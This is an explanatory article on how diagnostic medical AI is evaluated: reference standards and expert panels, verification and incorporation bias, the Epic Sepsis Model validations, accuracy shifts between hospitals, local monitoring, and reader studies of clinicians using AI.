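The panel should first agree on written definitions, such as how large a nodule must be to count. Each expert then reads every case alone. If the experts start by discussing a case, the junior ones may defer to the senior ones, and nobody will know how often they would have disagreed.

The experts should not see the AI's output while they establish the diagnosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* (Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement for software that checks CT scans for 16 abnormalities. Two senior radiologists independently read all 229 scans without seeing the software's output or other radiologists' reports. They discussed their disagreements, and a third radiologist settled any that remained. The two later reread the scans with the software's output to classify its errors,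 but the researchers excluded these second readings from the reference standard.

Before resolving the disputes, the researchers measure how well the experts agreed. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when a disease is rare. Two experts who each flagged 2% of patients at random would agree on 96% of them, almost always because both had said "healthy". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

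Suppose two experts each flag 20 of 100 patients and agree on 90 of the 100. By chance they would both flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of patients and both clear 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the expected agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa covers larger groups of experts, and weighted kappa, used for graded scales, penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

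Kappa can be low even for routine tasks. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) cites a study in which two specialists looked for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots on 1,717 X-rays. They disagreed about 22% of the teeth, and kappa was 0.56.

Panels differ in how they settle disagreements. Kellerhuis and colleagues found that 33% of studies combined independent opinions by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, or dropped cases on which the experts disagreed. In another 27% the experts discussed every case, in 11% they discussed only the disputed ones, and in 8% an extra expert broke the tie. The method was unclear in about a fifth of the studies. Voting takes little effort, but two hurried readers can outvote the one who spotted the lesion. In a discussion that reader can point it out, although a forceful colleague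 can also talk the others out of a correct answer.

Whatever the method, Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against dropping patients on whom the panel disagrees. They also suggest recording how sure the experts were, which only 5% of the studies did. If two of three experts call a patient ill, researchers can keep the label as two-thirds instead of recording the patient as definitely ill. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) found that scoring models against such labels often changes which model scores best.

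### How the panel's method changes the score

The best-known demonstration is a Google study, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017). Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs for diabetic retinopathy, first alone and then, where they disagreed, in discussion until they reached consensus. The final grades put 210 photographs at moderate retinopathy or worse. Working alone, each specialist had caught between 74% and 82% of these. A majority vote of their individual grades would have caught 185, or 88%.

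The researchers then scored three versions of their model against both sets of grades:

| Model | AUC against majority vote | AUC against discussed consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original, with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Both columns use the same photographs and models. Switching to the consensus lowered the scores of the two earlier models but didn't change the final model's score, so the final model's lead over the original grew from 0.034 to 0.044. Krause and colleagues reasonably regard the consensus as the more rigorous standard, because discussion corrected errors such as mistaking dust on the lens for disease. But the specialists also refined the boundaries between grades during discussion, and the team chose the final model's settings using photographs graded by the same procedure. Some of the final model's advantage may therefore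 come from fitting those grading conventions.

A newer study shows how the choice of cases to re-read can bias the result. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* (Rothaus, Grün and colleagues, 2026) tested software that advises whether a patient with neovascular macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the retina, needs another injection. Measured against specialists' decisions in routine care, its sensitivity was 74.7% and its specificity 88.0%. Senior specialists then re-read all 72 examinations on which the software and the original specialists had disagreed, without seeing the software's advice or the original decision. Against the revised standard, sensitivity rose to 77.2% and specificity to 90.4%.

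When the seniors overturn a decision that the software disagreed with, the software gains a correct answer. It can lose one only if they overturn a decision it agreed with, but they re-read just 25 of those 357 examinations and changed one. If they had re-read the other 332 and changed them at the same rate, the software would have made about 13 more errors, enough to cancel its gain. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one case, but a fair revision still has to re-read the agreed cases too, or at least a large random sample of them.

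The choice of standard doesn't always matter this much. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a meta-analysis, found a pooled sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 89% in eight studies that used at least two experts, and 90% for both in seven studies that used other methods. However, differences between the patients in the two groups of studies could be hiding an effect of the standard.

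### Scoring a perfect AI against imperfect experts

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the experts who set the labels have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. They label 180 of the ill patients and 40 of the healthy ones as ill, 220 in all. A perfect AI flags all 200 ill patients, but only 180 of them are among those 220, so its measured sensitivity is 180 ÷ 220, or about 82%. Its measured specificity is about 97%, because the 20 ill patients whom the experts missed are counted as false alarms.

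The 82% is the experts' own positive predictive value, so it falls as the disease becomes rarer. If only 5% of patients were ill, the same perfect AI would appear to have a sensitivity of 49%.

The direction of the error depends on whether the AI and the experts make the same mistakes:

| AI | True sensitivity and specificity | Measured sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 82%, 97% |
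| As good as the experts, with unrelated errors | 90%, 95% | 75%, 93% |
| Copies the experts exactly | 90%, 95% | 100%, 100% |

When an AI is scored against experts' labels, one that copies the experts' mistakes scores higher than one that always gives the correct diagnosis. A developer who both trains and tests a model on these labels is therefore rewarding it for imitating the experts, mistakes included. The developer can't tell from the scores whether a real product is diagnosing correctly or copying the experts. Telling the difference requires information the experts did not have, such as a biopsy result.

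### When only flagged patients get the definitive test

Doctors don't usually take biopsies from people who seem healthy. If the AI's output influences who gets the definitive test, it causes verification bias. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The AI flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Everyone it flags gets a biopsy, but only a random tenth of the others do.

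| AI's output | Biopsy? | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Yes | 80 | 90 |
| Cleared | Yes | 2 | 81 |
| Cleared | No | 18 | 729 |

The true sensitivity is 80%, and the true specificity is 90%. A researcher who counts only patients with a biopsy will find a sensitivity of 80 ÷ 82, or 98%, and a specificity of 81 ÷ 171, or 47%. Assuming that everyone without a biopsy is healthy corrects the specificity but leaves the sensitivity at 98%. Multiplying the second row by ten corrects both, since each patient in that row represents ten whom the AI cleared. This works only because the tenth of cleared patients who had a biopsy were chosen at random. If doctors had picked the cleared patients who looked most unwell, the row would not represent the rest.

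Real studies have this problem because expert time is short. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* tested software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on 5,042 CT scans from a London hospital trust. Radiologists reviewed the roughly 93 scans that the software had flagged and a random sample of 107 that it had cleared. To calculate accuracy for all 5,042, the researchers assumed that every unreviewed scan was free of clots. Each of the 107 represents about 46 cleared scans, so one missed clot among them would suggest about 46 among all the cleared scans, but the researchers would count only one.

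A study can at least show how much the missing diagnoses might change its results. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, the software caught all 25 patients known to have retinopathy that needed referral, a sensitivity of 100%. But 33 other patients lacked a complete reference standard, and the software had cleared 15 of them. If one of those 15 needed referral, sensitivity would be 96%, and if all 15 did, it would be 62.5%.

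### When the AI helps to set the label

Incorporation bias arises when the AI's output becomes part of the reference standard. Suppose an AI misses 20 of 100 ill patients, and the panel sees its output before deciding. If the panel accepts the AI's negative result for ten of the 20, it labels those ten healthy, and measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 80 ÷ 90, or 89%.

Kellerhuis and colleagues found that 18% of studies showed the panel the result of the test under evaluation. Showing it may help, since experts diagnose better with more information, but Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend withholding it because nobody can predict whether that benefit will outweigh the bias it introduces. *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies* describes a more defensible use of AI-assisted labels. The researchers compared the original pathologist's diagnoses with a consensus that a second pathologist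 reached with the AI's help, but they did not treat that consensus as an independent standard.

A panel that reads the same image as the AI can share its errors, even if the AI's output is hidden. Both will miss a lesion that the image doesn't show, and the AI's miss will count as a correct answer. Alkhattab and Bokhary call this correlated error to distinguish it from incorporation bias proper. Of the 44 dental AI studies they examined, 33 took their labels from a human reading of the same image, and one did not make the source of its labels clear. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray showed only 27% of the inflamed root tips that a microscope confirmed. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92% in a study that compared it with readers of the same X-rays, and 48% in a study that compared it with specialists reading three-dimensional scans. The studies also differed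 in size and patients, so the reference standard may not explain the whole gap.

Inputs other than images can cause the same problem. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, seems to have relied on signs that clinicians suspected sepsis.

### Panels from the training hospital

Suppose the pathologists at one hospital tend to diagnose borderline prostate tissue as cancer. A model trained on their reports will learn to do the same. If the developer then asks three of these pathologists to label the validation set, they will agree with the model on borderline cases, even if they work independently, never see its output and reach a high kappa. Pathologists elsewhere might call many of the same patients healthy, and agreement with the panel can't show whether the hospital's habits are right. This can happen even when nobody on the panel has a financial tie to the developer.

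Outside experts help correct for local diagnostic habits, but some cases are difficult for experts everywhere. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) collected 190 images of skin conditions that several AI models had all misclassified. They showed these to six experienced dermatologists, along with 80 images that the models had all classified correctly. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between the dermatologists' majority diagnosis and the dataset's labels was 0.61 on the images the models got right and 0.08 on those they got wrong. Poor image quality explained part of the difficulty, and some of the labels may be wrong. For images like these, a different kind of test is more useful than a second panel of experts.

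Researchers can measure a hospital's grading habits directly. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for prostate biopsies, has one lead pathologist re-grade samples from nine groups of patients. If the AI agrees poorly with a hospital's own grades but well with the lead pathologist's, the hospital's grading may explain the disagreement. However, this check would favour the AI if the same pathologist had also graded its training cases.

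*Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of ear tests that did not involve AI, used two panels of three experts and had both assess 20 patients to see how far the panels agreed. A developer could do the same with one panel from the hospital that supplied the training data and one from elsewhere, and report the AI's accuracy against each panel's diagnoses.

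## Why accuracy changes between hospitals and over time

A model that has learned one hospital's diagnostic habits may do worse at the next, and those habits are only one of the things that vary between hospitals. External validation measures the effect by testing a model on patients from a place or source not used in its development. It used to be rare. *Show and tell* (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025) searched nine leading medical informatics journals for machine-learning papers published between 2010 and 2023, and only 3.7% mentioned external validation in the title, abstract or keywords. A keyword search is a rough measure, but 232 of the 239 papers it found came from the last five years of that period, so the practice is spreading.

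### What differs between hospitals

The mix of patients can change a model's accuracy even within one hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the newer version of the Epic Sepsis Model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham network. Its AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. An emergency department sees people with sprained ankles as well as people in shock, who are easy to tell apart. In intensive care, nearly everyone has abnormal vital signs and blood tests, so sepsis is harder to pick out. A hospital that treats sicker patients can therefore expect a lower AUC from the same software. Across nine hospitals, the original version also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once,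 according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Disease rates matter even if ill and healthy patients look the same everywhere, because positive predictive value and calibration depend on them. If p is a patient's risk, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and the correction for a new hospital is:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital ÷ odds of disease at the old one)

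Suppose a model correctly gives a patient a 20% risk at a hospital where 10% of patients are ill. At a hospital where 5% are ill, a patient with the same findings has a risk of about 11% (odds of 0.25 × (0.053 ÷ 0.111), or about 0.12), but the model will still give 20% unless someone corrects it.

Scanners differ in sharpness, contrast and noise, and a model can mistake an unfamiliar machine's noise for disease. Models that read medical records are similarly affected by differences in record-keeping. The newer Epic sepsis model cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour until the laboratory has reported a blood count, so the same software gives more warnings at a hospital with a faster laboratory. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the wait for blood counts left 10% of sepsis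 cases without a usable score at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, but 30% at the University of Michigan.

Treatment habits affect both the model and the reference standard. The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so it had less information in hospitals that started them late. Sepsis-3, the international definition most researchers use, counts an infection as suspected only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. A hospital that orders cultures readily will therefore record more sepsis, even if its patients are no sicker.

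Accuracy can also change over time at a single hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran to January 2022. The two sets overlap by more than ten months, so time may not fully explain the drop.

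### A pneumonia model that could recognise the hospital

Differences between hospitals can also make a model look better than it is. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A model trained on X-rays from both had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.82 on X-rays from the third, in Indiana.

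The researchers also trained a model to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct more than 99.9% of the time. Such a model can use clues unrelated to the lungs, such as the metal letter that marks the patient's left or right side. Disease rates differ so much between the hospitals that simply ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUC of 0.86 for pneumonia. Within either hospital, the same ranking is no better than chance.

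Keeping all of a patient's X-rays in either the training set or the test set does not prevent this kind of shortcut, because a new patient's X-ray also contains features that identify the hospital. The experiment does not show how much the pneumonia model relied on these features, but developers who pool data from several hospitals should report the AUC for each hospital separately, since identifying the hospital cannot improve the AUC when all the X-rays come from the same one.

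### The original Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells the health record software used by more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record, and it calculates a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents.

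In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They examined 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, using only scores from before the onset of sepsis. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 sepsis cases it flagged involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the cases where a warning could have helped most.

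Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports Epic's reply that the analysis ignored the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. Epic also said the threshold was low and better suited to a rapid response team screening broadly than to ward doctors. Tuning might have helped, but changing the threshold does not affect the AUC. Raising it would have reduced false alarms only by missing more cases, and the model already missed two-thirds of them. The threshold used, a score of 6, was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

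Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, offered a better defence of Epic's figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. In his view, Epic's analysis was not wrong but tested something different: whether the model could predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

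Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and scored the same model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
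| Before any sign that clinicians were treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for fluids, antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, and in 85% of sepsis cases at least one came before the patient met the criteria. Without help from these orders, the model did no better than chance. (News reports turned the 0.87 into a claim that the model was right 87% of the time, but an AUC is not a share of patients.)

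Some of the fall occurs because early prediction is harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Its drop was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, and the difference of 0.06 roughly indicates how much Epic's model depended on clinicians having already acted.

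The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's is the best-known example of a medical model failing at a new hospital, but the table shows a larger gap between figures from the same hospital. Differences between hospitals may well have contributed to the gap between Epic and Michigan, but the comparison can't show how much. Results were also poor at some other hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas.

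After the study by Kamran and colleagues, Epic cited published work in which the model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44%, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). A model with a poor AUC could still save lives if its alerts made staff more watchful. But the 44% figure came from comparing patients before and after the hospital introduced the alerts, a method Dutta and colleagues consider highly open to bias. Greater awareness of sepsis can lead a hospital to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if treatment doesn't improve.

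### The newer version

Epic released a second model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of one weighted sum, and each hospital can train it on its own records. Epic also switched to the Sepsis-3 definition, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports. Three evaluations appeared in 2026, the third by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*:

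| Evaluation | Setting | Encounters | Trained on local records? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Four health systems | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Nine hospitals, one network | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Three hospitals, one network | 31,951 | No | 0.86 |

These results are close to Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.88. Wong and colleagues also ran the original model on the same patients, and it did worse at every site, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

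The newer model depends much less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUCs fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC under Sepsis-3 when the cutoff was the first culture or antibiotic order, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the cutoff was the first lactate order.

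Local training may not explain the improvement. The version without local training did about as well at the Tufts hospitals as the locally trained version did elsewhere, but with different patients and a slightly different way of identifying sepsis. None of these three studies tested both versions on the same patients.

Wong and colleagues used the same definition of sepsis and the same method at all four health systems, so the 0.10 spread in AUC they found is better evidence of real differences between hospitals than the dispute over the original model. The model did best where most sepsis began in the emergency department and worst at the two large referral centres, which treat more complicated patients. Four sites are too few to tell which of these differences explains the spread. The definition of sepsis mattered about as much as the hospital. Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.85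 under one official American definition and 0.94 under another, using the same patients and scores.

All the AUCs in the table use one score per hospital stay, usually the highest. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this overstates the accuracy of a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes. For patients with sepsis, they had used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignores any false alarm earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alarms. When they instead tested each hour whether a recent high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues scored individual predictions in other ways and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within 4 to 12 hours.

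### Home and away in 171 studies

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of models that regulators had approved or hospitals had put into use. In the places where they had been developed, the models' average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 77.3% for clinicians. Elsewhere, the models averaged 74.1% and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.45).

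The gap of nearly nine percentage points between the home and away figures may have causes other than moving the model. The figures come from different studies, of different products and diseases, published over more than two decades. Accuracy also depends on the share of patients who are ill, and developers may have been more closely involved in the home tests. Chen and colleagues compared AI with clinicians within each group, where both had judged the same cases. They report no test of whether the AI's accuracy differed between the groups, and a significant lead in one group but not in the other does not establish that the leads differ.

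The definitions are also loose. "Home" means the country or city where the developers built the model, and "away" means another country or city. A model built in Shanghai and tested in Beijing seems to fit both. The split also appears to leave out some studies, since the clinicians' overall average of 77.8% is higher than their average in either group.

Clinicians scored almost the same in both groups, so the cases from elsewhere were probably not much harder on average. This supports the idea that moving a model lowers its accuracy, but only indirectly, because the review's two groups involved different clinicians and different diseases. Measuring the loss requires running one model on patients from both places, with the same reference standard, as Zech and colleagues did.

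### A local check before adoption

A hospital considering a product can test it on its own patients by running the model on every eligible patient from a recent period, without acting on the output, and comparing the results with a reference standard it trusts. It should also count the patients who received no score. At Michigan, using the same threshold as Wong and colleagues, the newer Epic model detected 60% of the sepsis cases it could score. It could not score 30% of cases, so it detected about 42% of the total, although patients who arrive with obvious sepsis may not need an automated warning.

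To check calibration, the hospital groups patients by predicted risk and compares each group's average prediction with the share who turned out to be ill. If every group is off in the same direction, a simple correction like the one for disease rates may be enough. If the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low, the correction has to change the spread of the predictions too. Staff also need to know that some products give scores that are not meant as probabilities. For example, a score of 60 from the newer Epic model does not mean a 60% risk.

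Hospitals also need local data to set the threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37. If the health system that needed 14 had used 37, it would have missed many more cases than it intended.

The results from Mass General Brigham show what a hospital gives up by moving the threshold. Per 10,000 encounters, 294 of them with sepsis, they work out roughly as follows:

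| Threshold | Sepsis cases flagged | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (a score of 9) | 242 | 52 | 1,880 | 11% |
| Higher (set to catch 60%) | 176 | 118 | 700 | 20% |

Raising the threshold spares staff about 1,180 false alarms but misses 66 more people with sepsis, or one for every 18 false alarms avoided. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what each alarm leads to. If a nurse can rule out sepsis in two minutes, the lower threshold is attractive. If every alarm leads to antibiotics and blood tests, or if staff have begun to ignore the alerts, the higher threshold may be safer.

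Hospitals can also mute repeat alerts for several hours, as Wong and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, an early false alarm could silence a later alert that mattered, and the hour-by-hour AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance.

An acceptable overall result can hide large differences between groups of patients. With a single threshold of 25 at the Tufts hospitals, the results by age were:

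| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% |

The model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases in younger adults and raised false alarms for about a third of older patients without sepsis. A lower threshold for younger adults would catch more of their cases with little downside, since they have so few false alarms. But the data include only 54 sepsis cases in younger adults, so the model's true sensitivity for this group could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%. The hospital should collect more cases before choosing a threshold.

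### One validation or many

A successful external validation shows that a model worked at certain hospitals during a certain period. Its accuracy depends on patients, equipment and habits, which differ between hospitals and change over time. Some researchers therefore argue that no single study can validate a model permanently, and that each hospital should test it before adoption and regularly afterwards. The review *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* argues for continued checks for these reasons. *SMART*, a 2026 proposal for documenting clinical AI, gives an example plan in which the hospital reviews calibration and subgroup AUCs every quarter, and validates the model again if the disease rate shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72.

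The main objections to local validation are cost and small numbers of patients. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study, quoted by Fierce Healthcare, said that health systems should employ data scientists to validate models locally, but warned that complex models might present "insurmountable barriers" to doing so. Small hospitals would struggle to validate even a simple model. Estimating a sensitivity near 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 369 ill patients. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study together recorded 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. Even combined, they would need about 20 months to reach 369, and by then the model or the patients might have changed.

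Frequent checks on few patients also raise false alarms. Suppose a model's true AUC is 0.76 and a hospital tests it each quarter on 50 ill patients and many healthy ones. By chance alone, the measured AUC will fall below 0.72 in about one in six quarterly tests, and at least once in about half of all years. A hospital that revalidated the model after every low result would waste much of its effort, while one that ignored low results might miss a real decline.

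Accuracy is also hard to monitor when outcomes, such as death or a second cancer, take a long time to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests tracking an earlier substitute in these cases. For a model that predicts survival at 30 days, that might be survival at five days.

These objections are reasons not to ask every hospital to repeat a full validation, but they don't show that one outside study is enough. Small hospitals can pool their results, as the four health systems did without sharing patient records. They can also watch for changes they can detect without knowing patients' diagnoses, such as a jump in the number of alerts, a new scanner or a laboratory result that stops reaching the model. External validation is still needed because a hospital choosing between products can't run a local study of each one.

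### When the model changes the care

Once clinicians act on a model's output, its accuracy becomes harder to measure because they can prevent the outcome it predicted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call this problem confounding medical interventions in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Suppose 100 patients would develop a complication without treatment, and a model flags 80 of them along with 320 others. If treatment prevents the complication in half of the 80, only 40 of the 400 flagged patients develop it, and the measured share of correct alerts falls from 20% to 10%.

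| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Clinicians act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, complication occurs | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, no complication | 320 | 360 |
| Not flagged, complication occurs | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 20% | 10% |

The model has prevented 40 complications, but a routine check counts all 40 as false alarms. A hospital that looked only at these figures might switch off a useful product. Retraining the model on the new records could also do harm, by teaching it that the patients it used to flag were safe.

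Sepsis alerts can distort the figures in the opposite direction. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders help qualify the patient as a case, so the alert can be partly responsible for its prediction being counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the newer model went live, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four health systems already used the original model's alerts, so any effect of alerts in general would have been present before and after the switch.

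A model can harm patients while its measured accuracy stays high. If it predicts that certain patients will die despite treatment, doctors may withhold the treatment. The patients then die and the prediction looks right, though some of them might have lived if treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that such a model can keep a good AUC after deployment, while a beneficial model's AUC may fall. Good calibration after deployment doesn't show that a model is beneficial either. If its predictions match outcomes equally well before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it was not useful for making those choices.

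## Testing clinicians with and without the AI

Most diagnostic AI gives its output to a clinician, who decides what to do with it. Patients therefore depend on how accurate clinicians are when they use the software, which can't be worked out from the software's accuracy alone. Developers measure clinicians' accuracy with reader studies, which have them judge the same cases with and without the AI.

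### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

Suppose a doctor working alone recognises 80 of 100 ill patients. An AI flags 90 of the 100, and its errors are unrelated to the doctor's. The AI will then be right about 18 of the 20 patients the doctor would miss, and wrong about 8 of the 80 the doctor would catch. The doctor's sensitivity with the AI depends on what happens when the two disagree:

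| How the doctor responds | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Sensitivity with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 80% |
| Always follows the AI | 18 of 18 | 8 of 8 | 90% |
| Follows it half the time | 9 of 18 | 4 of 8 | 85% |
| Trusts it at the wrong times | 3 of 18 | 6 of 8 | 77% |
| Always knows when it is right | 18 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 98% |

The AI's own sensitivity is 90% in every row.

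Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgment. A doctor may accept a wrong answer from the software, or may stop looking once it has found nothing. Pathology experts sometimes accepted wrong answers in the experiment that Battiato and colleagues cite.

Doctors also leave good advice unused. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) report results from an earlier experiment in which doctors diagnosed six written cases. The median score was 92% for the language model GPT-4 alone, 76% for doctors who could consult it, and 74% for doctors with ordinary reference sources.

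On cases about how to manage a patient, GPT-4 scored 42%, doctors using it 41% and doctors without it 34%. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield suggests that doctors using GPT-4 may have unconsciously deferred to it. That is possible, but they could also have reached the same average by correcting some of its mistakes and adding a few of their own. Researchers can settle the question by reporting separately how clinicians responded to correct and incorrect advice.

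### The steps of a reader study

The standard design is the multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several clinicians (the readers) each judge many cases. For some types of image-reading software, American rules require evidence that the product improves readers' performance. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains how to collect this evidence.

The developer first recruits readers who resemble the product's future users. Readers from a single clinic may share habits that clinicians elsewhere lack. Nobody who helped set the reference standard should be a reader.

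Developers then choose the cases, usually an enriched set. The FDA allows them to include more difficult cases than a clinic would see, provided the cases fall within the intended use, but advises against choosing cases by how the AI performed on them. Difficult cases give the AI more room to help. RevealAI-Lung estimates whether a lung nodule is cancerous, and Innolitics' *K251769*, a summary of the software's FDA submission, describes a study of ten readers and 108 cases matched by nodule size. Large nodules are more often cancerous, so the matching removed one of the readers' best clues. Their AUC was 0.538 without the AI, barely above chance, and 0.719 with it. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary practice, where readers can use size.

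In a crossover design, each reader judges half the cases with the AI and half without it, then judges the same cases again after a break with the two halves swapped. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 readers each judged 30 prostate MRI scans this way, with a four-week break. Any improvement from practice benefits both conditions equally.

In the alternative, a sequential design, the reader commits to an answer and then immediately sees the AI's output. This suits software meant as a second check, but a reader who knows that help is coming may be less careful the first time, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit. The FDA suggests withholding the AI on a random share of cases and telling readers which ones only after they have answered.

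The break in a crossover study, called the washout period, gives readers time to forget the cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks. In *BAT-RM* (2026), a study of software that outlines structures for cervical cancer radiotherapy, a pilot with three readers and 20 cases found no significant recall after 14 days. The pilot was too small to rule out recall, and the researchers sensibly waited four weeks in the main study. But some readers don't come back after a long break. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 17 of 68 participants missed the second session after a 28-day washout.

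Readers should not see the reference diagnoses or their own earlier answers. But they always know whether they are using the AI, so a reader who hopes the product succeeds can try harder with it.

The developer also chooses the primary comparison in advance, usually the change in AUC averaged across readers. The FDA suggests that readers first make the decision they would make in practice, such as whether to call a patient back, and then rate their suspicion on a finer scale. The decisions give sensitivity and specificity, and the ratings give the AUC. Reporting both is important because the AUC can rise without any change in decisions. If the AI raises a reader's suspicion of a real cancer from 30 to 45 out of 100, the AUC may rise even though the reader still doesn't call the patient back.

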